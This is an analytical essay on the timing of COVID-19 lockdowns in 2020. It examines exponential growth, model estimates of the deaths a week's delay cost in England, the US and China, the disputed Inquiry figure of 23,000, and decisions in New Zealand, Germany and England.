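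Poor data contributed to the wrong rate and hid how many people were already infected. On 6 March, the detailed case list that modellers received included only three hospital patients whose infections had no link to travel. By 21 March, hospitals reported 2,156 COVID-19 patients. Ferguson estimates that the epidemic grew about 16-fold in that time. Nearly all of the remaining 45-fold increase came from better counting. The list of 11 March still missed more than 90% of hospital patients, which made the epidemic look about two weeks younger than it was.

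This is closest to forgetting that the data were old, but SAGE had not forgotten. Before 10 March, Ferguson and Edmunds had worked out a rough correction for the lag:

1. If 1% of infected people die, each death implies about 100 infections.
2. Those people developed symptoms about two weeks before the death.
3. If the epidemic has grown tenfold since then, each death implies about 1,000 infections now.

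On this basis, SAGE estimated on 10 March that Britain had as many as 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Tenfold growth in two weeks corresponds to a doubling time of 4.2 days. A three-day doubling time would have given 25-fold growth and an estimate of about 13,000 to 25,000. Ferguson now considers SAGE's range far too low, mainly because many early COVID-19 deaths in Britain had probably gone unrecorded. The modellers accounted for the lag but could not correct for the missing deaths.

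The explanation closest to exponential growth bias is that Johnson could not follow the science. If he had been unable to follow the growth projections in March, he would have been failing to compound a known rate. Vallance wrote in his diary that the prime minister was "clearly bamboozled", but the entry is from 4 May 2020, six weeks after the lockdown, and followed a meeting about schools. It is evidence that Johnson struggled with scientific advice, but not that this delayed the lockdown. Vallance also told the Inquiry that on a call with European science advisers, one said that their country's leader had enormous problems with exponential curves, and the advisers laughed because the same was true everywhere.

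The minutes from March contain only one hint of such a problem. On 24 March, Johnson told the Cabinet he was optimistic that the virus might not be spreading exponentially in the UK, though he said he wasn't complacent. It was too early to see any effect of the lockdown in the figures, but he may have meant that earlier measures were slowing the growth. In any case, Johnson did not have to extrapolate from a doubling time himself, because his advisers had done it for him. Whitty says they first used models to show decision-makers how quickly very low case numbers could become very high ones. The paper of 18 March gave Johnson an estimate of when London's beds would be full.

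If fear of public fatigue delayed action, that would be another case of officials understanding the growth but choosing to wait. At a press conference on 9 March, Whitty warned that if the government acted too early, people would tire of the restrictions and struggle to keep to them. This concern may have strengthened the case for waiting in early March, but it is a poor explanation for the delay in the last week. On 16 March, SAGE agreed to base its advice on hospital needs and model projections rather than on the limited evidence about whether people would comply.

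## What one week of delay cost

The harm from starting distancing measures a week late depends mainly on how fast infections are doubling. Suppose daily infections double every three days until measures take effect at 10,000 a day, then halve every ten days. About 43,000 people catch the virus before the measures take effect and 144,000 after, or roughly 188,000 in all. If the same measures take effect a week earlier, daily infections peak at 10,000 ÷ 2^(7/3), which is about 2,000. The curve has the same shape at a fifth of the height, so the wave infects about 37,000 people.

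In general, if P is the peak number of new infections a day, the whole wave infects about

P/g + P/h

people, where g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time before the measures and h is 0.693 divided by the halving time after them. Moving the same measures changes only P. Starting a week earlier divides P, and so the whole wave, by 2^(7/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | One week earlier divides the wave by | Fewer infections, one week earlier | Fewer infections, two weeks earlier |
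|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 | 80% | 96% |
| 4 days | 3.4 | 70% | 91% |
| 5 days | 2.6 | 62% | 86% |
| 7 days | 2.0 | 50% | 75% |

The rule holds only if infections grow at a steady rate until the measures take effect, and if the measures would work equally well a week earlier. Earlier measures might work less well, because people who have heard of fewer deaths may be less willing to comply. The rule also requires that few people are immune yet and that few new infections arrive from abroad afterwards. It covers only a single wave, so an infection counts as prevented even if the same person catches the virus in the autumn. Applying the rule to deaths also requires a constant fatality rate. The arithmetic is not specific to viruses, and a delay in responding to AI-enabled cyberattacks could also be counted in doublings.

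Ferguson used this reasoning in June 2020, when he told MPs that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days, so a lockdown a week earlier would have cut the death toll "by at least a half", according to Research Professional News. At that pace, the rule gives a reduction of 70% to 80%, so his claim was cautious.

### Estimates for England, the United States and China

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) gives the published estimate closest to the rule. They fitted three growth rates to confirmed cases in England. Cases multiplied by about 1.21 a day at first, by 1.06 from around 21 March, and by 0.96 from early April. They then simulated the epidemic with both the voluntary measures of mid-March and the lockdown starting a week earlier, and found 74% fewer cases by 1 June. At 1.21 a day, cases multiply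 by 3.8 in a week, so the rule also gives 74%. This agreement is weak evidence for the rule, because the simulation is essentially the rule with random variation added. But the growth rate is plausible, because it implies a doubling time of 3.6 days, close to the 3.7 days Ferguson found in hospital figures.

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, used a far more detailed model, the one behind the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's estimate. It tracks infections by age in each of England's seven health service regions and treats care homes and hospital patients separately. The team fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibody surveys, then changed the date of the lockdown. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95%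 credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, ran from 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later raised deaths to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700).

For the United States, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) combined each county's reported cases with data on people's movements. In their published results, as given by Arnold and colleagues, acting one week earlier would have averted 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have averted 89% of both. The two-week reduction in deaths amounts to more than 59,000 lives, according to Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented*. The preprint's one-week estimates were slightly higher, and the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) gives their intervals in its summary of *Differential Effects of Intervention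 Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*.

With steady growth, each week of earlier action should cut deaths by the same factor. If acting one week earlier would have left 46% of the deaths, acting two weeks earlier should have left 21%, but the American model's estimate is 11%. Growth was therefore probably faster in early March than in the week just before the measures, perhaps because Americans had already begun to keep their distance. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, which appraised the preprint, noted that the model lumps all measures together and that its results apply mostly to large cities.

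*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai et al., 2020) simulated the spread of the virus between 340 Chinese cities, using smartphone data on travel. Acting one, two or three weeks earlier would have reduced cases by 66%, 86% or 95%, and the virus would have reached 192, 130 or 61 cities instead of 308. Acting one, two or three weeks later would have multiplied cases by 3, 7 or 18. A five-day doubling time gives almost exactly these changes in cases. However, Lai and colleagues estimated the virus's contagiousness from early data on Wuhan, the same kind of data that led British planners to expect slow growth. If the virus spread faster, they underestimated how much delay increased cases.

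| Estimate, measures one week earlier | Reduction | Uncertainty | Doubling time at which the rule gives the same reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, confirmed cases (Arnold and colleagues) | 74% | 30,317 to 50,636 cases left, from 158,339 | 3.6 days |
| England, deaths (Knock and colleagues) | 48% | 21% to 67% | 7.4 days |
| United States, reported infections (Pei and colleagues) | 57% | 55% to 68% around the preprint's 62% | 5.7 days |
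| United States, reported deaths (Pei and colleagues) | 54% | 46% to 62% around the preprint's 55% | 6.2 days |
| China, cases (Lai and colleagues) | 66% | 50% to 82% (middle half of simulations) | 4.5 days |

The Inquiry used the 48% figure; the rounded death totals give 47%. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, describes two more estimates. In a German model, a five-day shift in timing changed total cases at least threefold. In a Chinese model, acting five days early instead of five days late reduced total cases from 351,874 to 40,991. Both results fit a doubling time of about three days. All these models assume that infections grow exponentially until people reduce their contacts, which is partly why they all show great harm from delay. They differ mainly in how fast they assume infections grew.

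### Why the English figure is below the rule

A doubling time of 7.4 days is twice as long as the hospital figures suggest, so the rule must leave out something in Knock and colleagues' model. Slow growth in the model can't fully explain the difference, because locking down a week later multiplied deaths in the North East and Yorkshire by about 3.5, which implies a doubling time of 3.9 days. The factor was only 2.2 in London, where a larger wave would have reached more people who were already immune.

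Care homes are a likely reason. They accounted for an estimated 28% of COVID-19 deaths by 1 August. In the model, the virus spreads so easily inside a home that halving residents' contact with outsiders hardly changes the number who die, so deaths in care homes would fall much less than infections outside them. As an extreme case, suppose that 28% of deaths don't depend on the date of the lockdown, while the other 72% follow the rule with a four-day doubling time. Starting a week earlier then reduces total deaths by 51%, and starting a week later multiplies them by 2.7. The model's results were 47% and 2.7.

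Knock and colleagues didn't break down their estimate this way, so the match could be a coincidence. An earlier lockdown would surely have kept the virus out of some homes altogether. The result also depends on the details of the model. An earlier version, which Wood quotes in *Covid and the lockdown effect*, had first-wave deaths falling by 57%, from 36,700 to 15,700.

### The correction of the 23,000 figure

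According to the executive summary of the Inquiry's November 2025 report, modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. On 19 February 2026 Ed Humpherson, director general of the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the Inquiry that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the estimate's certainty. He did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

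Humpherson also pointed out that the sentence described the wrong scenario. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the deaths that would have been prevented by introducing the voluntary measures on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March. Knock and colleagues had not stated this in their paper.

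Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, and said the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. Connah said the main report was worded more carefully and that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. Connah also replied that the paper had been unclear about the voluntary measures, and that the regulator's point did not change the position because the report had already explained that models rest on assumptions.

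That answer addresses the wording adequately but is weak on the scenario. Describing a different policy from the one modelled is a separate mistake from understating uncertainty. A lockdown on 16 March without earlier advice would probably have saved fewer lives than the modelled policy. The corrected scenario also fits better with another of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings, that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

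Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, went further than the regulator. As Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, they argue that the model depends on untestable assumptions about growth and public behaviour and mixes legal restrictions with voluntary changes. They are right that it mixes the two, and the wide interval supports their complaint about a single precise number. They also object that the figure came from a scenario exercise, not a peer-reviewed, replicated study. But Knock and colleagues did publish their model in a peer-reviewed journal, after fitting it to what happened in 2020. The objection about replication is more serious, because two statisticians rebuilt the model and got a different answer.

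### Were infections already falling?

One of the two was Simon Wood, who has made the strongest case against the English estimate. Confirmed cases depend on testing, so Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from deaths:

1. Count deaths by the day on which they occurred.
2. Estimate how long fatal infections last, typically three to four weeks, and how much that varies.
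3. Find a smooth curve of new fatal infections that reproduces the daily deaths after those delays.

The resulting curve was already falling before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown, and R was probably below 1. A separate survey, REACT-2, supports this. It asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and infections reconstructed from their answers peaked slightly earlier than that curve. Some respondents may have mistaken another illness for COVID-19, but Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that such mistakes could not explain the whole decline.

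They also reject the common argument that lockdowns must have worked because cases rose until the lockdown and then fell. Governments impose lockdowns as a last resort while cases and deaths are still rising, and every wave ends eventually, so the same pattern would appear even if lockdowns did nothing. In ten European countries, Wood and colleagues found that only two lockdowns coincided with the turning point in infections, Belgium's first and Italy's second. In the other waves, infections peaked before the lockdown or began to fall without one.

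Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, then rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model. In the original, the trend in contact rates could change only at selected policy dates. When Wood and Wit used the data to determine the timing instead, infections again fell before the lockdown. Wood adds in a magazine article that the original model used a time from infection to hospital about three days shorter than in its cited sources. Using too short a time dates infections too late, and three days is a large error when the dispute is about a single week.

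Wood's method has weaknesses too. Many patients caught the virus in hospital and may have died sooner after infection than others, which could shift the estimated peak in either direction. Better treatment from late March could move the estimate up to a day later. It is therefore uncertain whether R was just above or just below 1 on 23 March, but growth had clearly slowed. Even Arnold and colleagues, who blame the late measures for many deaths, found that growth in confirmed cases slowed between 20 and 23 March, too early for the lockdown to have caused it.

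This reduces the estimated benefit of an earlier lockdown alone. If infections peaked on 19 March, a lockdown that took full effect on 16 March would have removed three days of growth instead of seven. At a four-day doubling time, that would have cut infections by at most 40%, and by less if growth was already slowing. But in Wood's reconstruction, infections also rose steeply before the peak, so the peak would have been far lower if people had reduced their contacts a week sooner, for whatever reason.

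A lockdown can also save lives after the peak by making infections fall faster, which increases h in the formula. Wood accepts that the English lockdown can only have reduced R further. In *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, the mathematician Oliver Johnson (2025) uses deaths from early 2021 to show how much the speed of the fall can matter. Deaths fell by 28% a week during England's third lockdown, and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. Had deaths fallen by only 10% a week, the total would have been 65,100, even though R would still have been below 1.

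### Voluntary behaviour and legal orders

Other critics argue that people would have kept their distance without being ordered to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare visits to American businesses on either side of state and county borders where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. This is good evidence that fear of the virus caused most of the drop. But business visits are an imperfect measure of infection, since they leave out private gatherings. The comparison also measures only what an order added once people were already staying away, so it doesn't show how much reducing contacts earlier would have helped.

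Voluntary caution can also come late. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites Atkeson and colleagues, who found that growth in daily deaths fell to almost zero within 20 to 30 days of a region's 25th death, however fast it had been at first. They used this finding to question whether lockdowns worked. But people who wait for a certain number of deaths before becoming cautious are neglecting exponential growth. Suppose 1% of infections are fatal, deaths follow infection by three weeks and infections double every four days. By the 25th death, about 95,000 people have been infected. A warning based on the growth rate could prompt the same voluntary response sooner.

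Arnold and colleagues' growth factors allow a rough estimate of what an earlier legal order alone would have done in England. In a week, cases multiply by 3.8 at the initial rate but only by 1.5 at the slower rate of late March. If the lockdown had come a week earlier and the voluntary measures had started when they did, England would have avoided a week of the slower growth. Cases by 1 June would have been a little over a third lower, compared with 74% lower if both had come a week earlier. This calculation attributes the entire decline that began in April to the lockdown, so it probably overstates the legal order's effect.

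Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that the effect of an order depends on what people are already doing. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, found that locking down one or two weeks earlier would usually have reduced hospital admissions substantially. The result for moving the second lockdown one week earlier was inconclusive, because contacts were already falling before it began. In US states, *Evaluating Effectiveness of Public Health Intervention Strategies for Mitigating COVID-19 Pandemic* estimates that R had fallen by 0.76 six days after a lockdown, but by only 0.13 a week after a stay-at-home order. Voluntary changes in behavior over the same days may have caused some of the larger fall.

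The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), argues that the Inquiry's 48% is not credible because a meta-analysis by Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023) found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. The 3% is an average effect of lockdowns across many places, whereas the 48% is the effect of moving both advice and a lockdown forward while infections were doubling every few days. Legal orders could have a small average effect even if reducing contacts earlier had a large benefit. The 3% figure is still evidence against crediting the order alone with saving all 23,000 lives.

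Paton also cites a study in *Health Economics* that found no lower excess mortality in countries that imposed lockdowns earlier. This is more direct evidence about timing, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in such comparisons. A government may act early because its outbreak looks worse, and excess deaths include deaths from later waves and other causes. By contrast, Arnold and colleagues cite work by Papadopoulos and colleagues that linked earlier distancing to lower COVID-19 mortality worldwide. Across the 50 US states, *Amplitude-Phase Analysis of the COVID-19 Point Process and the Early Countermeasures* (2026) found that the shape of the infection curve was related to the timing of restrictions and not to their overall extent. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of orders generally changed the time to the peak by only about a day, with a larger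 effect in regions that acted late. These findings are all correlations, and they are too inconsistent to estimate the effect of one week of delay.

Sweden shows that a country can reverse a wave of infections without a full lockdown. Wood estimates that fatal infections there began to fall only a day or two after Britain's. But Sweden still had to reduce contacts, and its experience doesn't show that doing so a week later would have been harmless.

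### The price of a false alarm

The estimates of lives saved all start from an epidemic that really happened. A government deciding early doesn't know whether it faces one, and may close schools and businesses for a threat that would have faded anyway. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's measures cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output, and argue that the economic damage could itself shorten lives. Even with generous assumptions about the lives saved, they estimate that each year of life saved cost more than ten times the £30,000 the health service will normally pay for one.

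If the threat is real, acting early doesn't have to mean more weeks of lockdown. Arnold and colleagues estimate that starting a week earlier would have cut the time England needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Oliver Johnson points out that the benefits of a lockdown shrink exponentially as deaths fall, while its harms keep accumulating. Of the 33,773 deaths in early 2021, all but 1,721 came in the first 60 days. This favours short, strict measures over long ones.

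A rough calculation shows how likely a real epidemic must be for an early lockdown to be worthwhile. If each victim loses ten years of life, as Wood and colleagues assume, preventing 23,000 deaths is worth £6.9 billion at £30,000 a year. Suppose an unnecessary lockdown lasts two weeks before the government notices its mistake, while starting early in a real epidemic adds no cost. The furlough scheme paid the wages of idle workers at an average of £3.7 billion a month. If that is the only cost counted, the false alarm costs about £1.7 billion, and acting early is worthwhile if the chance of a real epidemic exceeds 20%. If the cost is instead the £1 trillion spread evenly over two years, two weeks cost about £19 billion and the threshold rises to 74%. The threshold depends much more on the cost of the measure than on the exact doubling time.

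Some of the people saved by an earlier lockdown might also have died later. Knock and colleagues warn that the second wave could have been larger unless the autumn measures had come earlier too. Postponing infections would still have helped, because treatment was improving. They estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave alone.

Britain came close to locking down unnecessarily in December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading fast. The government's modelling group warned that acting late might not prevent very high hospital admissions, and Wood and colleagues read its advice as a strong case for a fourth lockdown. The government decided against one. The number of patients in hospital then matched only the lower part of a scenario in which Omicron was a tenth as severe as the previous variant, a possibility the advice had not presented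 as credible. Omicron was still dangerous, and more than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 between that November and the following June. But the modellers had mainly overestimated its severity, and the growth rate alone could not have shown them that.

Better measurement would make early action less risky. Wood and colleagues note that British laboratories could process 1,500 tests a day on 11 March 2020 and more than 6,000 by 20 March. They add that a fraction of the later capacity would have been enough for a random survey of the population. Sampling for such a survey did not begin until 25 April.

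## Leaders who explained the growth: New Zealand, Germany and Britain

If governments were slow to act in 2020 mainly because they misjudged exponential growth, a leader who understood it should have acted early. Three decisions from that year allow a rough test. Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, described the growth to the public and locked the country down two days later. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor and a physicist by training, calculated in September how cases would double, but national restrictions did not begin for another five weeks. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, had been through the spring wave and had scientists urging him to act, but he waited until November.

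### New Zealand, 23 March 2020

Ardern announced New Zealand's lockdown on the same day that Johnson announced Britain's, so she was early only relative to the size of her country's outbreak. "We currently have 102 cases. But so did Italy once," she told the country in *‘The stark choice’* (2020). The Northern Advocate reported the next day that Italy had gone from five cases to more than 40,000 in four weeks. That is 13 doublings, or about one every two days. Per head, New Zealand's 102 cases roughly matched the 1,543 that Britain had counted on 16 March, a week before the two announcements. But British testing missed far more infections, and most of New Zealand's known cases were still linked to overseas travel.

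Officials could not trace the source of two cases, which Ardern took as evidence that the virus was spreading locally. If local spread took off, she said, cases would double every five days. At that rate, 102 cases would pass 100,000 in 50 days. Modelling that Cabinet had seen that morning suggested up to tens of thousands of deaths without a lockdown. Ardern also allowed for the reporting lag, warning that cases would probably keep rising at first because the virus was already spreading, and that the measures would have to last four weeks.

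British ministers had also heard a doubling time of about five days that week, so a higher estimate of the growth rate doesn't explain why Ardern acted sooner. The two governments differed more in which outcomes they would accept. British planners had spent early March trying to flatten an epidemic they expected to run its course, whereas Ardern called the worst case "simply intolerable". Her speech was a public justification, though, so it doesn't show whether the doubling time, the news from Italy or the two untraced cases persuaded her ministers.

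In *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control*, Binny, Baker and colleagues (2021) simulated what would have happened if the strictest lockdown had begun on other dates. They kept its length the same and counted cases and deaths until the end of seven weeks of strict rules. The last row instead covers the whole epidemic. Elimination means nobody in the community still has an active infection five weeks after those rules end.

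| Start of strictest lockdown | Reported cases | Deaths | Chance of elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 953 | 14 | 63% |
| 25 March (actual date) | 1,448 | 23 | 66% |
| 30 March | 2,373 | 39 | 57% |
| 4 April | 3,988 | 67 | 38% |
| 14 April | 11,534 | 200 | 7% |
| Never | 1.8 million | 31,905 | 0% |

The simulation using the actual dates came close to the real totals of 1,503 cases and 22 deaths. A 20-day delay multiplied cases by eight, which is three doublings, or one every 6.7 days. New Zealand's outbreak was therefore growing more slowly than Britain's, and a week of delay would have roughly doubled it. The 20-day delay would also have ended the country's chance to eliminate the virus, so the harm would have been greater than the extra cases alone. Starting the lockdown before 25 March seems to make elimination slightly less likely, but only because one traveller in the data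 arrived before the lockdown and fell ill near its end.

The last row is the least reliable. Binny and colleagues assumed that each infected person would infect 1.8 others until too few people were left to infect, but rising deaths would surely have made many New Zealanders stay at home. The researchers also doubt that an earlier lockdown was practical, since the government needed time to arrange for essential services to keep running.

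New Zealand had advantages unrelated to understanding growth. It reported its first case on 28 February, according to NZHistory, a week after the news of local transmission in Lombardy, so its government could watch Italy's hospitals fill before the virus had spread far at home. As an island country, it could also close its border to everyone except residents and citizens, which it did on 19 March. In Binny and colleagues' simulations, delaying the border closure by five days added only 10% to the number of cases, compared with 64% for delaying the lockdown by five days. But that result covers only a short delay, so it doesn't measure the benefit of being remote, or of being able to keep the virus out once the lockdown had worked.

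In *Going hard and early* (2021), Cumming judges that New Zealand was not well prepared for a pandemic, and credits nimble policymaking, strong leadership and a cooperative public for its success.

### Merkel's sum

On 28 September 2020, Merkel told the leaders of her party that Germany could have 19,200 new infections a day by Christmas. She explained the figure to reporters the next day, as The Local's *‘More masks, less parties’* describes:

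1. In June, Germany had about 300 new infections a day.
2. By late September it had 2,400 on some days, eight times as many, so the number had doubled three times in three months.
3. Three more doublings by the end of December would give 2,400 × 8 = 19,200.

She called this the "essence of exponential growth". Merkel had compounded correctly, but her starting figures made growth look fast because she compared a low number from June with the worst days of September. Handelsblatt (2020) wrote that daily infections had only about tripled since June, and the official count on the day of her explanation was 2,089. Another tripling would have meant about 6,300 cases a day by Christmas, so a sceptic could reasonably have called her forecast alarmist.

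Germany passed 19,200 daily cases seven weeks before Christmas. The Local reported just over 19,000 cases on Saturday 31 October and 19,990 the following Thursday. Daily cases rose almost tenfold from 29 September to 5 November, doubling about every 11 days. Merkel had assumed they would double every month. With a ten-day doubling time, her method would have given 19,200 cases on 29 October.

Merkel's mistake was to apply the summer's average growth rate to the autumn. The federal and state governments had reasons to expect faster growth, and listed some of them in their joint decision of 29 September, *Videoschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2020). Temperatures were falling, people were spending more time indoors, and some neighbouring countries already had more daily cases than at the end of March.

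Contact tracing was another reason. Merkel said that Germany could control the pandemic only by tracing chains of infection. But health offices have a fixed number of staff, while cases double. By late October, many offices could no longer trace every contact, and officials did not know the source of infection in more than three-quarters of cases. Once tracing fails, infected people go on meeting others and the doubling time shortens. Anyone who extrapolated a steady growth rate from the summer was assuming that tracing would still work with eight times as many cases.

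### Why Germany waited until November

Merkel's warning may have made the problem look less urgent than it was, because state premiers who trusted it would have expected almost three months to pass before daily cases reached 19,200. She also told her party that the economy must keep running, according to Reuters' *Merkel coronavirus infections could hit 19,200 a day in Germany* (2020), and told reporters that Germany must avoid another shutdown at all costs.

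Germany's 16 states set most of the rules, so Merkel needed their premiers to agree. On 29 September they agreed to limit gatherings in public or rented venues to 50 people once a region reached 35 weekly infections per 100,000 inhabitants, and to 25 people once it reached 50. They could not agree on a rule for parties at home, so they only recommended a limit of ten guests in the worst-hit regions.

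The states faced very different outbreaks. That day North Rhine-Westphalia recorded 564 new cases and Thuringia recorded two, according to *Lagebild* (2020), a report by the joint crisis unit of the interior and health ministries (Gemeinsamer Krisenstab BMI-BMG). A premier whose state had two new cases had a fair argument against closing anything. Regional thresholds allow such a state to stay open, but they tie action to the level of infections, not to how fast they are growing. If infections double every month, a region takes about 15 days to go from the first threshold to the second. If they double every ten days, it takes five, so the region would cross the second threshold before anyone knew whether the first set of limits had worked.

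The premiers met Merkel again on 14 October and agreed on further measures for regions with many infections. The measures were "Not hard enough for Merkel", according to the subtitle of *New corona rules* (2020). According to DocCheck's *Auf frischer Tat ertappt*, daily cases had reached 6,638, and she said the country might have to admit in ten days that it had not stopped the rise as it had wanted. On 17 October, in an appeal published as *Transkript Podcast „Corona-Appell“* (2020), she told Germans that the virus was spreading even faster than at the start of the pandemic. That was wrong if she meant the growth rate, since cases in Europe had doubled about every three days before the first lockdowns.

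On 28 October Germany's federal and state governments agreed to close restaurants, bars, cinemas and gyms from 2 November, while schools and shops stayed open. They explained in *Videokonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2020) that infections were doubling about every seven days and intensive-care patients about every ten, and that the later they reversed this growth, the longer or broader the restrictions would have to be. They also offered 75% of the previous November's revenue to smaller businesses that had to close, within a programme of up to €10 billion. That spending would have been harder to justify five weeks earlier, when there were 2,000 cases a day.

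By 5 November, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, estimated R at 0.81. The restrictions had been in force for only three days, too short a time to affect reported cases. Infections had therefore probably begun to slow before the restrictions took effect, perhaps because of the October rules or because people had heard the warnings. Cases then stayed high, falling only slightly. In mid-November Merkel wanted tougher rules, but the states put them on hold. She regretted that things sometimes moved "a little too slowly", according to The Local's *Merkel says Covid-19 restrictions ‘are among most difficult decisions’ in her career* (2020). By then she acknowledged that infections were no longer growing exponentially, so she had to base her argument on how high they still were.

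Bodo Ramelow, Thuringia's premier, later explained why he had resisted. In January 2021 he told the broadcaster MDR that the chancellor had been right in October and he had been wrong, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2021), which is hostile to him. He said he had misjudged the threat and had believed for too long that there were easier ways to deal with it. Ramelow had heard the forecast, so someone had already done the calculation for him. But his answer does not show whether he doubted the growth or trusted milder measures to stop it. He had also objected on legal grounds in October, when Thuringia attached a statement to the joint decision insisting that parliament should authorise such severe restrictions.

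### England's missed circuit breaker

In July 2020 Johnson seemed to expect a second wave. He told a meeting it was "perfectly obvious" that the virus could get out of control again, and he spoke of "a complete re-run of March". Vallance recorded both remarks on 27 July (*Extracts from Sir Patrick Vallance's Notebooks*).

On 21 September, SAGE advised ministers to consider several measures for immediate use, starting with a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown meant to bring infections back to a low level. The next day, Johnson asked people to work from home if they could and told pubs to close at 10 p.m. On 12 October he announced three tiers of local restrictions. The second national lockdown, which he announced on 31 October, began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice.

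The head of NHS England told ministers that the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital had risen from 500 to 3,000 over September. That implies a doubling time of about 12 days, much longer than the three to four days of March, so waiting a week multiplied the number of patients by only 1.5. A circuit breaker would still have gained a good deal of time. Suppose infections double every 12 days, and halve every ten days during a two-week lockdown:

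1. After two weeks of lockdown, infections are at 38% of their starting level.
2. Without it, they would have grown to 224%, about six times as many.
3. If the old growth then resumes, infections return to their starting level after another 17 days.

The lockdown would have gained the government about a month. Opponents could fairly object that ministers would then face the same decision again, so its value depended on using the month to improve testing or to bring more people closer to vaccination. On 18 September, Vallance heard that Johnson did not want to do anything yet and had apparently told Whitty that a vaccine was nearly ready. A vaccine that close was a reason to act sooner, because people who avoided infection for a few months might be vaccinated before they were exposed. Britain approved its first vaccine in December.

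The notebooks contain some evidence that Johnson found the data difficult. On 3 August he looked at a graph with one line going up, one stable and one rising slowly, and asked which was stable. But the entries from the weeks of the decision are mostly about money and values. On 8 September Rishi Sunak, the chancellor of the exchequer, argued that the balance of risks had changed and the government should open things up. At the meeting on 18 September, Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, asked why they would wait if they were going to act anyway. Simon Case, the most senior civil servant, argued for waiting until the consequences were worse, apparently because people would then accept more. Vallance thought the whole meeting was "about managing Rishi".

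On 8 October, as hospitals filled, the scientists presented projections of infections and deaths. They expected more than 100 deaths a day within two weeks. Johnson responded, "Perhaps we should look at another approach and apply different values." He also wondered whether the virus came in waves that nobody could stop. In the first remark he was questioning whether the deaths justified the measures, and understanding the arithmetic better would not have settled that. The second is closer to a misunderstanding, but it is about whether lockdowns work, not how fast infections grow. On 25 October, less than a week before he announced the lockdown, he was still arguing for letting the virus spread.

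These are private notes by an adviser who was losing the argument, and some entries repeat what others had told him. Vallance dismissed Sunak's points against closing hospitality as "spurious" without recording them in enough detail to judge. Closing businesses had real costs, even if Sunak's arguments were weak. The position of Vallance's own side was also awkward to defend. On 12 October he wondered how to explain to the public that the government recommended its strictest tier but did not believe it would work.

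The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government imposed weak restrictions despite warnings. It concluded that a circuit breaker lockdown in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter or possibly unnecessary. This finding is more cautious than the Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths for the spring, and includes no estimate of lives saved.

### Who could decide, and what they feared

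The delays are not strictly comparable, because Merkel's forecast was a warning while the British and Welsh governments received advice to act. The last column shows whose agreement each decision needed.

| Government | Warning or advice | National restrictions began | Days between | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 23 March | 25 March | 2 | Cabinet |
| Germany | 29 September | 2 November | 34 | Chancellor and 16 state premiers |
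| England | 21 September | 5 November | 45 | Prime minister and senior ministers |
| Wales | 5 October | 23 October | 18 | Cabinet, mostly by consensus |

Divided authority explains part of the German delay. A chancellor who needs the agreement of 16 state premiers will tend to get only what the more reluctant ones accept, and those with few cases had the least reason to hurry. But England took longer, although Johnson needed far fewer people to agree. He had the power to overrule Sunak, and the Inquiry found that he often sidelined his Cabinet. In Northern Ireland, the parties in government disagreed openly, yet a circuit breaker began there on 16 October, almost three weeks before England's lockdown. It was set at four weeks, although advisers had wanted six.

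Merkel and Johnson are both imperfect examples of a leader who understood the growth and chose not to act. Merkel understood compounding but used too long a doubling time, and she could not have imposed a lockdown alone. Johnson had the power to impose one, and his advisers had given him the forecasts, but it is uncertain how well he understood them. Still, failure to compound a known rate explains little of either delay. It could have influenced some of the German premiers, and Ramelow's admission that he misjudged the threat is compatible with that.

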